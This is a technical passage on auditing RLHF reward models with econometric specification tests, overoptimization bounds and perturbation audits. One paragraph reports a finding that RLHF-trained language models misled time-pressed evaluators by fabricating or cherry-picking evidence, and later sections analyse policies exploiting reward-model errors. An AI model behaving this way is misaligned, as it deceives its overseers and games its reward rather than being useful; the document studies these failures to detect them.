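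Fitting the calibration slope before running such a test complicates it, because the residuals then depend on an estimate. Escanciano (2026), in *Locally Robust Kernel Specification Tests for Conditional Moment Restrictions*, corrects for this by removing from each function f whatever the fitted part of the model could absorb and computing each residual from a fit to other observations. In simulations with 50 to 150 penalized terms, an uncorrected test at the 5% level rejected correct linear models up to 17.7% of the time, while the corrected test rejected them 5.7% to 6.6% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected correct logistic models at most 6.9% of the time. A single slope estimated from thousands of comparisons should cause less trouble.

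The correction prevents the test from detecting any pattern that the fitted part can absorb. Escanciano added an interaction between two variables to the data. When the fitted part allowed no interactions, the test detected the pattern in up to 99.5% of trials. When the fitted part allowed them, the test rejected about as often as it would by chance. This is partly useful for an audit, because a test run after the slope fit does not flag a pure difference in scale. But an auditor who also includes length in the recalibration can no longer detect a length error. And if longer answers nearly always score higher, the slope alone will absorb much of the length error.

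| Test | Model under test | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| BAGofT | Retrained for each split | As data grow, if the model learns fast enough for the size of the test part |
| Strong calibration | Fixed | At any sample size with a single split; as data grow with cross-validation |
| Real against artificial outcomes | Fixed | As data grow, however good or bad the distinguisher |
| Kernel moment test | Fixed | As data grow |
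| SPARK | Retrained for each split | As data grow, under a condition like BAGofT's |
| Locally robust kernel test | Partly re-estimated | As data grow, even with slow-learning methods for the estimated part |

None of these experiments involved a reward model for language. The tests for fixed models use only predictions and outcomes, so the size of the network shouldn't affect their false-alarm rates. Dependence between comparisons could affect those rates, as in the cycle tests, so the auditor should keep each rater's or prompt's comparisons in one part of the data.

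### What a pattern means

A pattern in the residuals shows that the model and the raters differ systematically, but not why. The reward model may give a feature the wrong weight or miss it, as in the length example. The formula for choices may also be wrong. For example, raters may read less carefully when the better answer is longer, which in Xing's formula means a lower β and log-odds closer to zero.

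When every prediction is 70%, these two explanations fit equally well. Separate slopes of 0.48 and 1.64 for longer and shorter favourites reproduce the observed 60% and 80% just as exactly as the length term does. Pairs with other score gaps can tell them apart:

| Prediction for a response | Over-credited length: observed rate if longer / shorter | Uneven attention: observed rate if longer / shorter |
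|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% / 62% | 50% / 50% |
| 70% | 60% / 80% | 60% / 80% |
| 90% | 86% / 94% | 74% / 97% |

Pairs with nearly equal scores are the most useful here. If raters favour the shorter answer in those pairs, attention alone can't be the reason. However, raters might be biased against long answers by default, which would produce the same residuals as a model that over-credits length, so the residuals don't show whether the raters or the model is at fault.

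Differences between annotators can produce a pattern too. Suppose half of the raters pick the response with the higher reward 90% of the time and the other half pick it 50% of the time. A prediction of 70% is then right on average but 20 points off for each group. Adding features of the text won't help if both groups see the same kinds of pairs. The auditor can find this pattern only if the dataset records who gave each label.

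Errors that vary with a prompt's topic matter for KL-regularized fine-tuning but not for best-of-n selection. Both responses share the topic, so it can't raise one response's score relative to the other's. It can only change the slope of the log-odds against the score gap. If the observed log-odds follow a curve instead of a straight line as the gap grows, the logistic link may be wrong, and econometricians have separate tests for that. The most worrying errors vary with a difference between the two responses, such as length, because correcting them can change which response scores higher.

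The size of the error matters as well as its statistical significance, since a large enough sample makes even a trivial gap significant. But detecting a gap of 2 percentage points in a group with 70% predictions takes about 4,100 comparisons from that group for 80% power at the 5% level.

### Agreement with the labellers

If no test finds a pattern, the model agrees with the labellers as far as these features and this amount of data can show. It may still differ from the intended objective. If the labellers are biased, like those who preferred B's format in the earlier example, a reward model that has learned their bias passes the tests, and one with exactly the intended reward fails them.

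Raters can also be wrong in ways that no surface feature captures. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that language models trained with RLHF learned to mislead evaluators who were short of time, for example by fabricating or cherry-picking evidence. A reward model that perfectly predicted those evaluators' judgments would reward the fabrications, and its residuals would show no pattern.

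To find such errors, the auditor needs labels from people who don't share the bias, such as experts with enough time to check the evidence. The same methods then apply, with the experts' picks as the outcomes. With only 500 expert labels on pairs where the model predicts 70%, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points would be easy to detect.

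## Using specification tests from econometrics on deep reward models

Econometricians have tested models for misspecification since at least the 1950s. Their classical tests assume that a model has a modest number of parameters and that the data determine them uniquely. A deep reward model can have billions of parameters, and many different settings of them give identical scores. No published study appears to have applied RESET, Hausman's test, White's information matrix test or the Sargan–Hansen test to a deep reward model, so any account of how to adapt them is mostly inference.

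### RESET and link tests

James Ramsey proposed RESET in 1969 to check whether a straight line is the right shape for a regression. The analyst fits the line, adds the square (and perhaps the cube) of the fitted values as extra predictors, and tests whether their coefficients are zero. If the line is right, these powers should improve the fit only by chance. Link tests do the same for models such as logistic regression, in which a link function relates a score to a probability.

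For a reward model, the score gap Δ plays the role of the fitted value. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of Δ but leaves Δ² unchanged, so a squared term would make the prediction depend on which response comes first. The auditor should use an odd power instead:

log-odds of picking the first response = aΔ + cΔ³.

Here a is the calibration slope. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the cubic term. If the link is logistic and the votes are independent, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

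As with the residual tests, the comparisons have to be held out from training. The scores are then fixed numbers and the regression has two unknowns, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

In a made-up example, the scores equal the intended rewards exactly, but raters pick at random in 10% of comparisons.

| Score gap | Observed rate | Observed log-odds | Log-odds per point of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
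| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 | 0.76 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the last column would be constant. If the three gaps are equally common, the best single slope is 0.81, and its predictions are off by at most 1.6 percentage points. The cubic coefficient is about −0.016. An auditor needs about 7,000 comparisons to detect this curve with 80% power, and with 100,000 the test would almost certainly reject, even though the scores are perfect. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) similarly warns that a large sample can detect departures too small to matter, using a regression of weight on height where the group averages lie within 1.4 kg of the fitted line.

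### When a curved link is harmless

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies preference learning with an unknown link function. It models the probability of preferring one response to another as Φ(reward gap), where Φ can be any increasing curve from 0 to 1. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the choice probability depends on the prompt and responses only through one number, the reward gap.

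Kallus seeks the policy with the highest expected reward within a fixed limit on its KL divergence from the reference model. Under this limit, β adjusts to the scale of the rewards, so knowing the rewards up to per-prompt shifts and one positive scale factor is enough to find the policy.

It may seem that an unknown link leaves far more than that undetermined, because any increasing transformation of the gaps fits the choices equally well with a different link. But gaps also have to add up. Let m be a function that converts one possible set of gaps into another. If A leads B by u and B leads C by v, then A leads C by the sum on both scales, so

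m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

Any increasing function that satisfies this for all u and v is a straight line through zero. Kallus uses this to show that comparisons among three or more responses determine the policy even if the link is unknown, provided the gaps vary enough. In this setting, a curved link is harmless as long as it is the same for every pair and the training method doesn't assume the wrong link.

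Most reward datasets have only one pair per prompt, so no gap has to equal the sum of two others. A flexible network trained with the usual logistic loss can therefore compensate for a wrong link by distorting its scores. If raters follow the normal curve, as in the earlier example, the network can learn a gap of 1.67 where the intended gap is 1, and 3.76 where it is 2. Its predictions are then exactly right, so RESET passes the distorted scores, even though it can reject perfect ones. The larger gap is now 2.25 times the smaller one instead of twice, which doesn't matter for picking the better of the two responses but does matter for KL-regularized fine-tuning.

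The result also fails if the curve differs from pair to pair. Kallus notes that if raters merely pick the better response more than half the time, their choices reveal only the signs of the gaps, which generally don't determine the policy unless the rewards have a very simple form. Xing's raters with varying attention are an example.

Kallus proposes three ways to train a policy without assuming a particular link. One alternates between training the policy and refitting an increasing curve, another estimates the curve by averaging over similar gaps, and the third ranks pairs against other pairs. Kallus compares them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and assumes the logistic link. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO got worse as the link moved away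 from the logistic curve, while the averaging method did best throughout.

A small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B gave similar results, although the ranking method was the most stable there. Kallus simulated the preferences in both experiments, so they show what effects a wrong link can have but don't measure how far real raters depart from the logistic link.

Fitting an increasing curve could also provide a link test that isn't limited to cubic departures. An auditor could fit the curve to half of the held-out comparisons, then check whether it predicts the other half better than a logistic curve with a fitted slope.

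### Hausman's test

Jerry Hausman's test, from 1978, compares two estimates of the same quantity. Estimate b₁ is as precise as possible if the model is right but may be wrong otherwise, while b₀ is noisier but needs weaker assumptions. For a single number, the statistic is

H = (b₁ − b₀)² / [Var(b₀) − Var(b₁)].

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates. Variances normally add, but here one is subtracted from the other, because a fully efficient estimate is uncorrelated with its difference from any other valid one. If they were correlated, combining the two estimates would give a more precise one.

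An auditor can apply this test to the calibration slope. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all held-out pairs give a slope of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.03, and that pairs with a gap below 1 give 0.95 with a standard error of 0.05. The statistic is 0.15² / (0.05² − 0.03²), or about 14, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the logistic link can't be right for both small and large gaps.

Comparing the parameters of two networks doesn't show whether their reward functions differ. If we swap two hidden units along with their connections, the parameters change but no score does. Two training runs can therefore end with very different parameters and the same reward function. The auditor should instead measure the distance between the two networks' centred scores on a fixed set of responses, after rescaling the scores if their scale doesn't matter for the intended use.

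The variance formula fails too, because networks trained with penalties and early stopping aren't statistically efficient. Subtracting their variances could even give a negative number. The auditor has to use simulation to estimate how far apart the two sets of scores would be by chance.

### Refitting with different sampling weights

A Hausman test needs two fits that agree only if the model is right. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove a result about DPO that suggests how to get them. DPO has an implicit reward, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and a language model with limited parameters can express only some of these rewards. With unlimited data, DPO picks the expressible reward r that minimizes

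Σ n(pair) × KL(true preference probability ‖ probability under r),

where n(pair) is the number of times raters compared that pair. If the true reward is expressible, it brings every term to zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the answer depends on them.

In their example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the policy has only one adjustable number, α, so its implicit rewards always have the form α, −α, 0. Solving the minimization for different counts gives the following results.

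| Pairs that raters compare | Learned scores for responses 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| Almost only 1 and 3 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Almost only 1 and 2 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Almost only 2 and 3 | −2, 2, 0 |
| All three equally often | −0.43, 0.43, 0 |

The best response ranks last in the first row. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability, training then lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.85, even though the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If raters compare the other two pairs equally often, the reversal happens once they compare responses 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

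If the true rewards were −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, every row would give those scores. Fitting the model twice with different weights on the pairs therefore tests for misspecification. Gopalan and colleagues don't propose this test, so applying it to DPO or to reward models is an inference, though a Bradley–Terry reward model minimizes the same kind of sum.

The idea is well established for ordinary regression. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a regression quantity as well specified if it doesn't depend on how the predictors are distributed, and credits the econometrician Halbert White with a test based on reweighting. Its example relates the number of homeless people in Los Angeles neighbourhoods to local conditions. The coefficient for the share of minority residents is negative when the weights favour low values of that share and positive when they favour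 high ones, so no single slope could describe both. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related class of checks for survey models, based on invariance to small changes in the data.

For a reward model, the procedure could be:

1. Choose two sets of weights that depend on the prompts and responses but not on who won. One might favour pairs of similar length and the other pairs of very different length.
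2. Train the model with each set and measure the distance between the centred, rescaled scores on a fixed set of responses.
3. Train a model without weights, draw artificial picks from its probabilities for the same pairs, and repeat the first two steps on them. The model is right by construction for these picks, so the new distance is due to chance and training alone.
4. Repeat the simulation. The p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k of the N simulated distances are at least as large as the real one.

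Weights that depend on which answer won would invalidate the test. For example, giving more weight to comparisons that the longer answer won changes the preference probabilities.

The procedure takes a lot of compute. With 19 simulations, the smallest possible p-value is 5%, and reaching it takes about 40 training runs. Retraining only the last layer would take far less compute but would test only that layer.

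A large network may also be flexible enough to fit the training pairs under either set of weights, so the two fits can agree even if the model would fail on other pairs. Early stopping can make the fits differ even if the model is well specified, because the weights influence which pairs the network learns first, but the simulations should reproduce most of this difference. Like any test on the same labels, this one cannot detect a bias that the scores can represent.

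Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each training response an extra adjustable number to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25% of the questions in the MMLU-Pro knowledge test correctly before training on general preference data, 27% after training with DPO, and 39% after training with AuxDPO. This suggests that the misspecification matters in practice, but the extra numbers could also help for other reasons.

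### White's information matrix test

White's (1982) information matrix test compares two ways of measuring how much information the data carry about the parameters. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to an observation. Matrix A is the average of the second derivatives of −log p. Matrix B is the average of the gradient of log p times its transpose. If the model is correct, A and B are equal at the true parameters.

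With one parameter, the second derivative of log p is

p″/p − (p′/p)².

When the data come from p, the average of the first term is Σ p × (p″/p) = Σ p″, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1 for every value of the parameter. The average of the second derivative is therefore −(average of (p′/p)²), so A = B. If the data come from a different distribution q, the first term averages to Σ q × (p″/p), which generally isn't zero. *FIT* (2022) gives the same proof for many parameters.

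For pairwise picks, the test turns out to be closely related to RESET. Suppose the only parameter is the calibration slope a. Let w again be the outcome, 1 or 0, and let p now be its predicted probability, σ(aΔ). A little algebra gives

B − A = average of Δ²(1 − 2p)(w − p).

This is an average of residuals, each multiplied by a function of the score gap. For small gaps, 1 − 2p is approximately −aΔ/2, so the function is proportional to Δ³, the term that the link test adds. In the example where raters pick at random 10% of the time, B is about 4% larger than A.

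With q parameters, A and B each have q(q + 1)/2 distinct entries, and comparing them all works poorly in small samples. *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) reduces the comparison to one or two numbers. If A = B, all the eigenvalues of B⁻¹A are 1. One test checks whether the eigenvalues average 1, and the other also checks whether their reciprocals average 1. The second check is useful because eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1 but their reciprocals average 1.33. The paper reports good false-alarm rates and power in simulations of a model with two parameters for each of 15 arithmetic questions.

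### Why White's test fails for a whole network

These tests need invertible matrices, but a deep network's matrices usually aren't invertible. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) prove that for networks without nonlinearities, the rank of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) depends on the sum of the layer widths, while the number of parameters grows with the sum of their squares. Doubling every width therefore roughly doubles the rank but quadruples the number of parameters. Their formula also closely matched the numerical rank for networks with two common nonlinearities. Separately, the rank of matrix B can't exceed the number of comparisons.

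The zero eigenvalues reflect parameters that the data don't determine. In a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every score unchanged. The classical theory assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that the sample grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. Neither assumption is realistic here.

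The equality also holds only at the best-fitting parameters, and early stopping ends training before reaching them. Training for longer lets the network memorize labels, which creates a different problem. Suppose the network assigns 95% probability to the winner of every training pair. Each pair then contributes a factor of 0.05² = 0.0025 to B but 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to A. This 19-fold difference comes from memorization and would appear even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right.

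### A version for the last layer

In many reward models, the last layer is a weighted sum of features computed by the rest of the network. If the auditor freezes those features and refits the weights on new comparisons, the model becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. *Large-Scale Model Selection with Misspecification* (2018) gives A and B for this class of models. A is computed from the variances the fitted model predicts and B from the true variances, so A⁻¹B is the identity matrix when the model is right.

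This version seems defensible under a few conditions. The new comparisons must not have influenced the features and should far outnumber them. The auditor shouldn't penalize the weights, because a penalty moves them away from the best fit. The auditor must also remove redundant features, including any that depend only on the prompt, since these cancel in the difference and make A singular. Last layers often have thousands of features, so it would be sensible to reduce them to a few dozen combinations first.

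The test then shows whether a Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of these features can describe the raters' choices. It doesn't show whether the original last layer had the right weights, because the auditor has replaced them. B − A is again an average of residuals, now multiplied by 1 − 2p and by products of feature differences. The general residual tests from the previous section can look for these patterns and many others. White's test therefore adds little unless the auditor suspects that raters weigh the features differently from one another, which tends to produce this kind of pattern.

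### Tests of overidentifying restrictions

When a model has more equations than unknowns, the extra equations can be used to test it. Denis Sargan introduced a test based on this idea in 1958, and Lars Peter Hansen generalized it in 1982.

The driver from the earlier example took the bridge road with log-odds of 1 before the roadworks and −1 after them. Those two numbers determine how much the driver prefers one road to the other and one destination to the other, so there is nothing left to test. Now suppose that for a while each road leads to either destination with equal probability. The destinations then give the driver no reason to prefer either road, so the log-odds must be zero, the average of 1 and −1.

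If the driver takes the bridge road 60% of the time in this third period, the log-odds are 0.41. With 400 trips in each period, the standard error of the discrepancy is 0.13. The squared ratio of the discrepancy to its standard error is 9.8, which gives a p-value of 0.002, so we reject the hypothesis that a single reward explains all three periods.

A similar test is possible with only two environments if there are enough actions. Take n states, m actions, known transition probabilities and discount factors, and a demonstrator with the same entropy bonus in both environments. As before, each environment supplies n(m − 1) independent action probabilities, and the reward has nm values. If the environments differ enough, Cao and colleagues show, behaviour determines all of them except a common constant, which leaves nm − 1 unknowns. The number of restrictions is

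2n(m − 1) − (nm − 1) = nm − 2n + 1.

With 10 states and four actions, there are 60 observed numbers and 39 unknowns, which leaves 21 restrictions. With two actions, there is only one restriction, regardless of the number of states. If the demonstrator may be more careless in one environment than in the other, that difference is another unknown and reduces the number of restrictions by one.

The auditor finds the reward whose predicted log-odds come closest to the observed ones, weighting the errors by the inverse of their covariance matrix. The test statistic, J, is the minimum weighted sum of squared errors. With 21 restrictions, J exceeds 32.7 only 5% of the time if one reward explains both environments.

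More restrictions don't necessarily make a better test. Two identical environments would give 30 restrictions in this example, but these would only check that the demonstrator behaves the same way twice. The test can also miss real errors. If the driver takes the bridge road partly out of habit, that adds the same amount to all three log-odds. The third is still the average of the other two, so the test passes and the habit looks like a preference for the road.

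The cycle test for comparisons is also a test of overidentifying restrictions, with one restriction for each independent cycle. It uses only votes, so it works the same way whether or not the reward model is a deep network.

The count for two environments doesn't carry over so easily. It requires a list of states and enough observations of each one to estimate the action probabilities, but when the inputs are text or images, the same state rarely occurs twice. An auditor could instead train one network on demonstrations from both environments and a separate network for each, then compare their predictions of held-out choices. If the separate networks predict much better, a shared reward may not exist, although it may only be harder to learn. Running the same comparison on simulated demonstrators who share a reward would show how large a gap to expect from training difficulties alone.

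### Machine learning versions

Economists often use these tests with instrumental variables. Suppose the driver hears about traffic jams on the radio, but the dataset doesn't include those reports. The reports affect the driver's choice and are correlated with the recorded travel times, so omitting them biases an ordinary regression. An instrument is a variable that changes travel times but has no other connection to the choice. The classical test works only if there are more instruments than explanatory variables, because with equal numbers the residuals are uncorrelated with the instruments by construction.

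Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2026), in *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models*, avoid this by making a slightly stronger assumption, that the average error is zero for every value of the instruments. Like the residual tests with sample splitting, their test trains a method such as a random forest to predict the residuals on one part of the data. It then refits the linear model on the other part and measures how well the learned function predicts the new residuals, correcting for the fact that the coefficients are estimated. The false-alarm rate is correct in large samples even if the random forest predicts poorly, though poor predictions reduce the test's power. The test can't detect misspecification if some set of wrong coefficients still makes the average residual zero for every value of the instruments.

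A version for weak instruments collects the coefficients that the test doesn't reject. If it rejects every coefficient, the model is misspecified. Both versions are for linear models, but Scheidegger and colleagues sketch an extension to other models that set an average residual to zero, which should include logistic models of choices.

Flexible learners also make it hard to put error bars on anything computed from a learned reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) provides valid confidence intervals for such quantities, for example how much better one policy is than another. It uses the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities in place of the reward. As explained earlier, this differs from the true reward only by averaged shaping, which cancels when the auditor compares two policies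 in the same environment.

Van der Laan and colleagues' method corrects for errors in the learned action and transition probabilities, so the auditor can estimate these with flexible methods as long as the estimates converge fast enough. It could supply the standard errors that a Hausman test needs. Two groups of demonstrators in the same environment should imply the same difference in value between two policies if they share a reward and are equally consistent in their choices. But the method assumes that the discount factor is known and that demonstrators follow the maximum-causal-entropy model. If either assumption is wrong, the confidence interval can be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

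### What carries over to deep networks

The closest published practice is in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), which fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons made by language-model judges. It predicts held-out comparisons from these scores and from each pair's observed win rate, and treats worse predictions from the scores as a sign of misspecification. It also checks the largest residual and the cyclic component. These checks test whether the judgments are consistent, but not whether the judges share a bias, and they don't involve a deep reward model.

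The table sorts the four tests by what theory supports for such a model.

| Test | Carries over intact | Carries over on held-out predictions only | Does not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESET and link tests | Nothing | A cubic term or fitted curve in the score gap | The same test on training data |
| Hausman's test | Nothing | Comparing calibration slopes, or the centred and rescaled scores of two fits | Comparing network parameters, or subtracting variances of whole networks |
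| White's information matrix test | Nothing | A last layer refitted on new comparisons with frozen features | Any version that uses all parameters |
| Sargan–Hansen test | Cycle sums from repeated votes; two environments whose states the auditor can list | Comparing one shared reward network with separate ones | The count of restrictions when states are texts or images |

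## Checking the reward model away from its training data

The tests on held-out comparisons use responses like those in the training data, but optimizing a policy against the reward model shifts its outputs away from such responses. Optimization favors the responses that score highest, and these may have been so rare beforehand that no held-out sample contained them. A reward model can therefore pass every held-out test and still fail once developers optimize a policy against it.

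In a made-up example, nearly all of a language model's responses to a prompt have an intended reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in a million has an intended reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The average error is one millionth, and a held-out sample of 100,000 responses would include the bad one less than 10% of the time. A system that finds the highest-scoring response will always produce the bad one.

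### How test error limits regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves two results that seem to conflict. The first is that if the data distribution gives every state and action nonzero probability, then for any limit on regret, a low enough test error guarantees that regret stays within it.

In the one-step case, if the average error is ε and the rarest response has probability q, the error on any single response is at most ε/q. Choosing the highest-scoring response then loses at most 2ε/q, since the model can underrate the best response and overrate another. In the example, q is one in a million, so guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00000005. The bound is far weaker for real language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so the rarest has a probability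 of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷.

The second result starts from a fixed average test error ε, measured as a share of the reward's range. If a bad policy produces only outcomes that together make up less than a share ε of the data, a reward model can be wrong on exactly those outcomes, keep its average error below ε, and still make the bad policy optimal. Changing how the data is collected can't rule this out if there are more than 1/ε bad policies with no outcomes in common, because every data distribution gives at least one of them a share below ε. With ε at 1%, 101 distinct bad responses to a prompt are enough.

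The two results are compatible because the required error depends on the data distribution. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put this dependence into one formula. The difference between a policy's average learned reward and its average intended reward is at most

C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution),

where C² is the average, over the training distribution, of the squared ratio between how often the policy and the training distribution produce an outcome. A policy that always gives the one-in-a-million response has a C of 1,000. The root-mean-square error in the example is 0.001, so the bound is 1, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates this policy.

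*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret by a similar product and notes that the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large even when rewards are bounded. A lower bound in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this amplification. More data from the same source doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because a misspecified model's best fit depends on which responses the data contain, as the previous section explained. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the policy's responses change during RLHF, so even unlimited data from the starting policy may not be enough.

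### What regularization repairs

KL regularization should limit the damage, but how much it helps depends on β. As shown earlier, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/β). If ordinary responses all score about the same, a group of bad responses with total probability q and a score advantage g takes over most of the output when

g > β log(1/q).

In the example, g is 0.5 and log(1/q) is 13.8, so the threshold for β is 0.036. With β = 0.125, the policy gives the bad response 0.005% of the time. With β = 0.025, it gives that response 99.8% of the time, and the average intended reward falls from 0.5 to 0.001. Fluri and colleagues prove that low test error can coexist with high regret even under regularization, including the kind used in RLHF.

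The inequality also suggests how many responses an auditor should sample, though this is an inference. A group of bad responses can take over only if q is above exp(−g/β). If the largest plausible advantage g is 1 and β = 0.125, that threshold is about one in 3,000. A sample of 9,000 reference responses to the prompt then has a 95% chance of including at least one response from any group large enough to take over. The auditor needs to label only the highest-scoring responses, because a bad response without a high score can't take over. With β = 0.025, the auditor would need more than 10¹⁷ reference responses, and so would have to sample from an optimized policy instead.

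*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies unbounded rewards whose errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. A policy can then produce responses with an error above a large value t with probability c/t, which adds about c to its average score. For any c, the KL divergence from the reference model shrinks to zero as t grows. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the policy barely differs from the reference model and is no more useful.

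Regularization works much better if the error and the intended reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the intended reward has no upper limit. Relaxing the penalty then makes the intended reward grow without bound. But independence is a strong assumption. It fails in the one-in-a-million example, where the reward model is wrong only on the worthless response, so the result doesn't apply there.

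Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. This suggests these models' errors were light-tailed, though it doesn't show that the errors were independent of quality.

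### Reward Auditor step by step

An auditor can look for some of these weaknesses before training a policy, by changing inputs in ways that shouldn't matter. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, turn this idea into a statistical test. For each pair in a benchmark, the model's confidence is σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one). The procedure is:

1. Apply one kind of change, such as typing errors, to every prompt or every response.
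2. Subtract each pair's confidence after the change from its confidence before. Comparing pair by pair removes the variation between easy and hard pairs.
3. Compute t, the average drop divided by its standard error.
4. Flip the sign of each difference at random, recompute t, and repeat many times. If c of B repetitions give a t at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).
5. Compute the effect size, which is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the differences.
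6. Correct for the number of tests, and reject the model for this kind of change only if the drop is significant and the effect size exceeds a chosen margin.

The correction matters because 26 models and ten kinds of change make 260 tests, enough for about 13 false alarms at the 5% level. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the L p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/L, and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.014 and 0.04, with the rest above 0.05. The first four thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the auditor rejects the first three hypotheses. The method aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of all rejections. Zang and colleagues use a version that loosens the threshold for groups of changes where real effects seem common.

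The effect size can be misleading because it depends on how consistent a drop is as well as how large. An average drop in confidence of 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 2 gives an effect size of 1, while an average drop of 10 points with a standard deviation of 40 gives only 0.25. An auditor should therefore also report the average drop. The auditor should report accuracy as well, because a model that gives every response the same score would show no drop in confidence and would pass every test.

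### Which changes should leave the preference alone

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs. The table counts significant drops (p < 0.05) on its chat questions. The last column is a judgment about the intended reward, not a result from the paper.

| Change | Models with a significant drop | Largest effect size | Should the preference stay the same? |
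|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 2 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | 0.25 | Yes, except perhaps in code |
| Random username after the prompt | 12 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Random web link after the prompt | 13 | 0.53 | Usually, unless the user seems to be asking about the page |
| Typing errors in the prompt | 11 | 0.39 | Usually, unless they alter a name or number |
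| Synonyms in the responses | 20 | 0.45 | Only if the facts stay the same |
| Longer responses | 4 | 0.77 | Only if the content stays the same and brevity doesn't matter |
| Markdown structure in the responses | 9 | 0.91 | Only if the content stays the same |
| Responses translated | 22 | 0.74 | Doubtful if the user can't read the language |
| Responses translated and restructured | 11 | 0.70 | Doubtful, for the same reason |

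The paper's examples show how easily a rewrite can change the content. One original response correctly says that if the first of the month is a Monday, the twenty-third is a Tuesday. The longer version says it is a Wednesday, so a good reward model should score it lower. In the synonym example, the original wrongly calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef", and the rewrite removes the mistake.

The usernames and extra spaces therefore give the clearest evidence. For the rewrites, the auditor should have people compare a sample of the original and changed pairs to check that the difference in intended reward between the two responses stays the same. The individual rewards can change, since lowering both equally is only a per-prompt shift. But the difference shrinks if, for example, both responses are translated into a language the user can't read.

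The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. To test whether the drops predict training results, Zang and colleagues picked five reward models with low risk scores on the chat questions and five with high ones. They used each to train Llama-3-8B twice, once normally and once with perturbed prompts and responses, and GPT-5 compared the two policies. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk score and the perturbed policy's win rate was −0.881. The correlation between the reward model's change in accuracy under perturbation and that win rate was only −0.261, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models.

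This is encouraging, but choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, and the audit and the training both used RM-Bench chat data. The win rate also compares each policy only with its twin, so a reward model that produced two equally bad policies would do well.

### The confidence measure depends on the scale

Positive scaling changes σ(gap), and therefore the effect size, even for uses where the scaling is harmless. In a made-up example with two reward models, the second model's scores are the first's divided by five. A perturbation widens the score gap in half of the pairs and narrows it in the other half.

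| | Gaps in half of the pairs | Gaps in the other half | Average drop in confidence | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 → 1 | 5 → 3 | −3.4 points | −0.45 |
| Second model | 0.1 → 0.2 | 1 → 0.6 | 3.0 points | 0.55 |

Both models rank every pair correctly before and after the change. The first passes the test because its confidence goes up on average. The sigmoid is nearly flat at a gap of 5, so narrowing the gap to 3 lowers its confidence only slightly. The second model fails because its gaps lie where the sigmoid is steeper.

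This could affect the comparison of the 26 models, which include ordinary reward models, models trained with DPO and language models used as judges. Their scores have no common unit. A DPO model's score, for instance, is multiplied by β, so halving β halves every gap between its scores.

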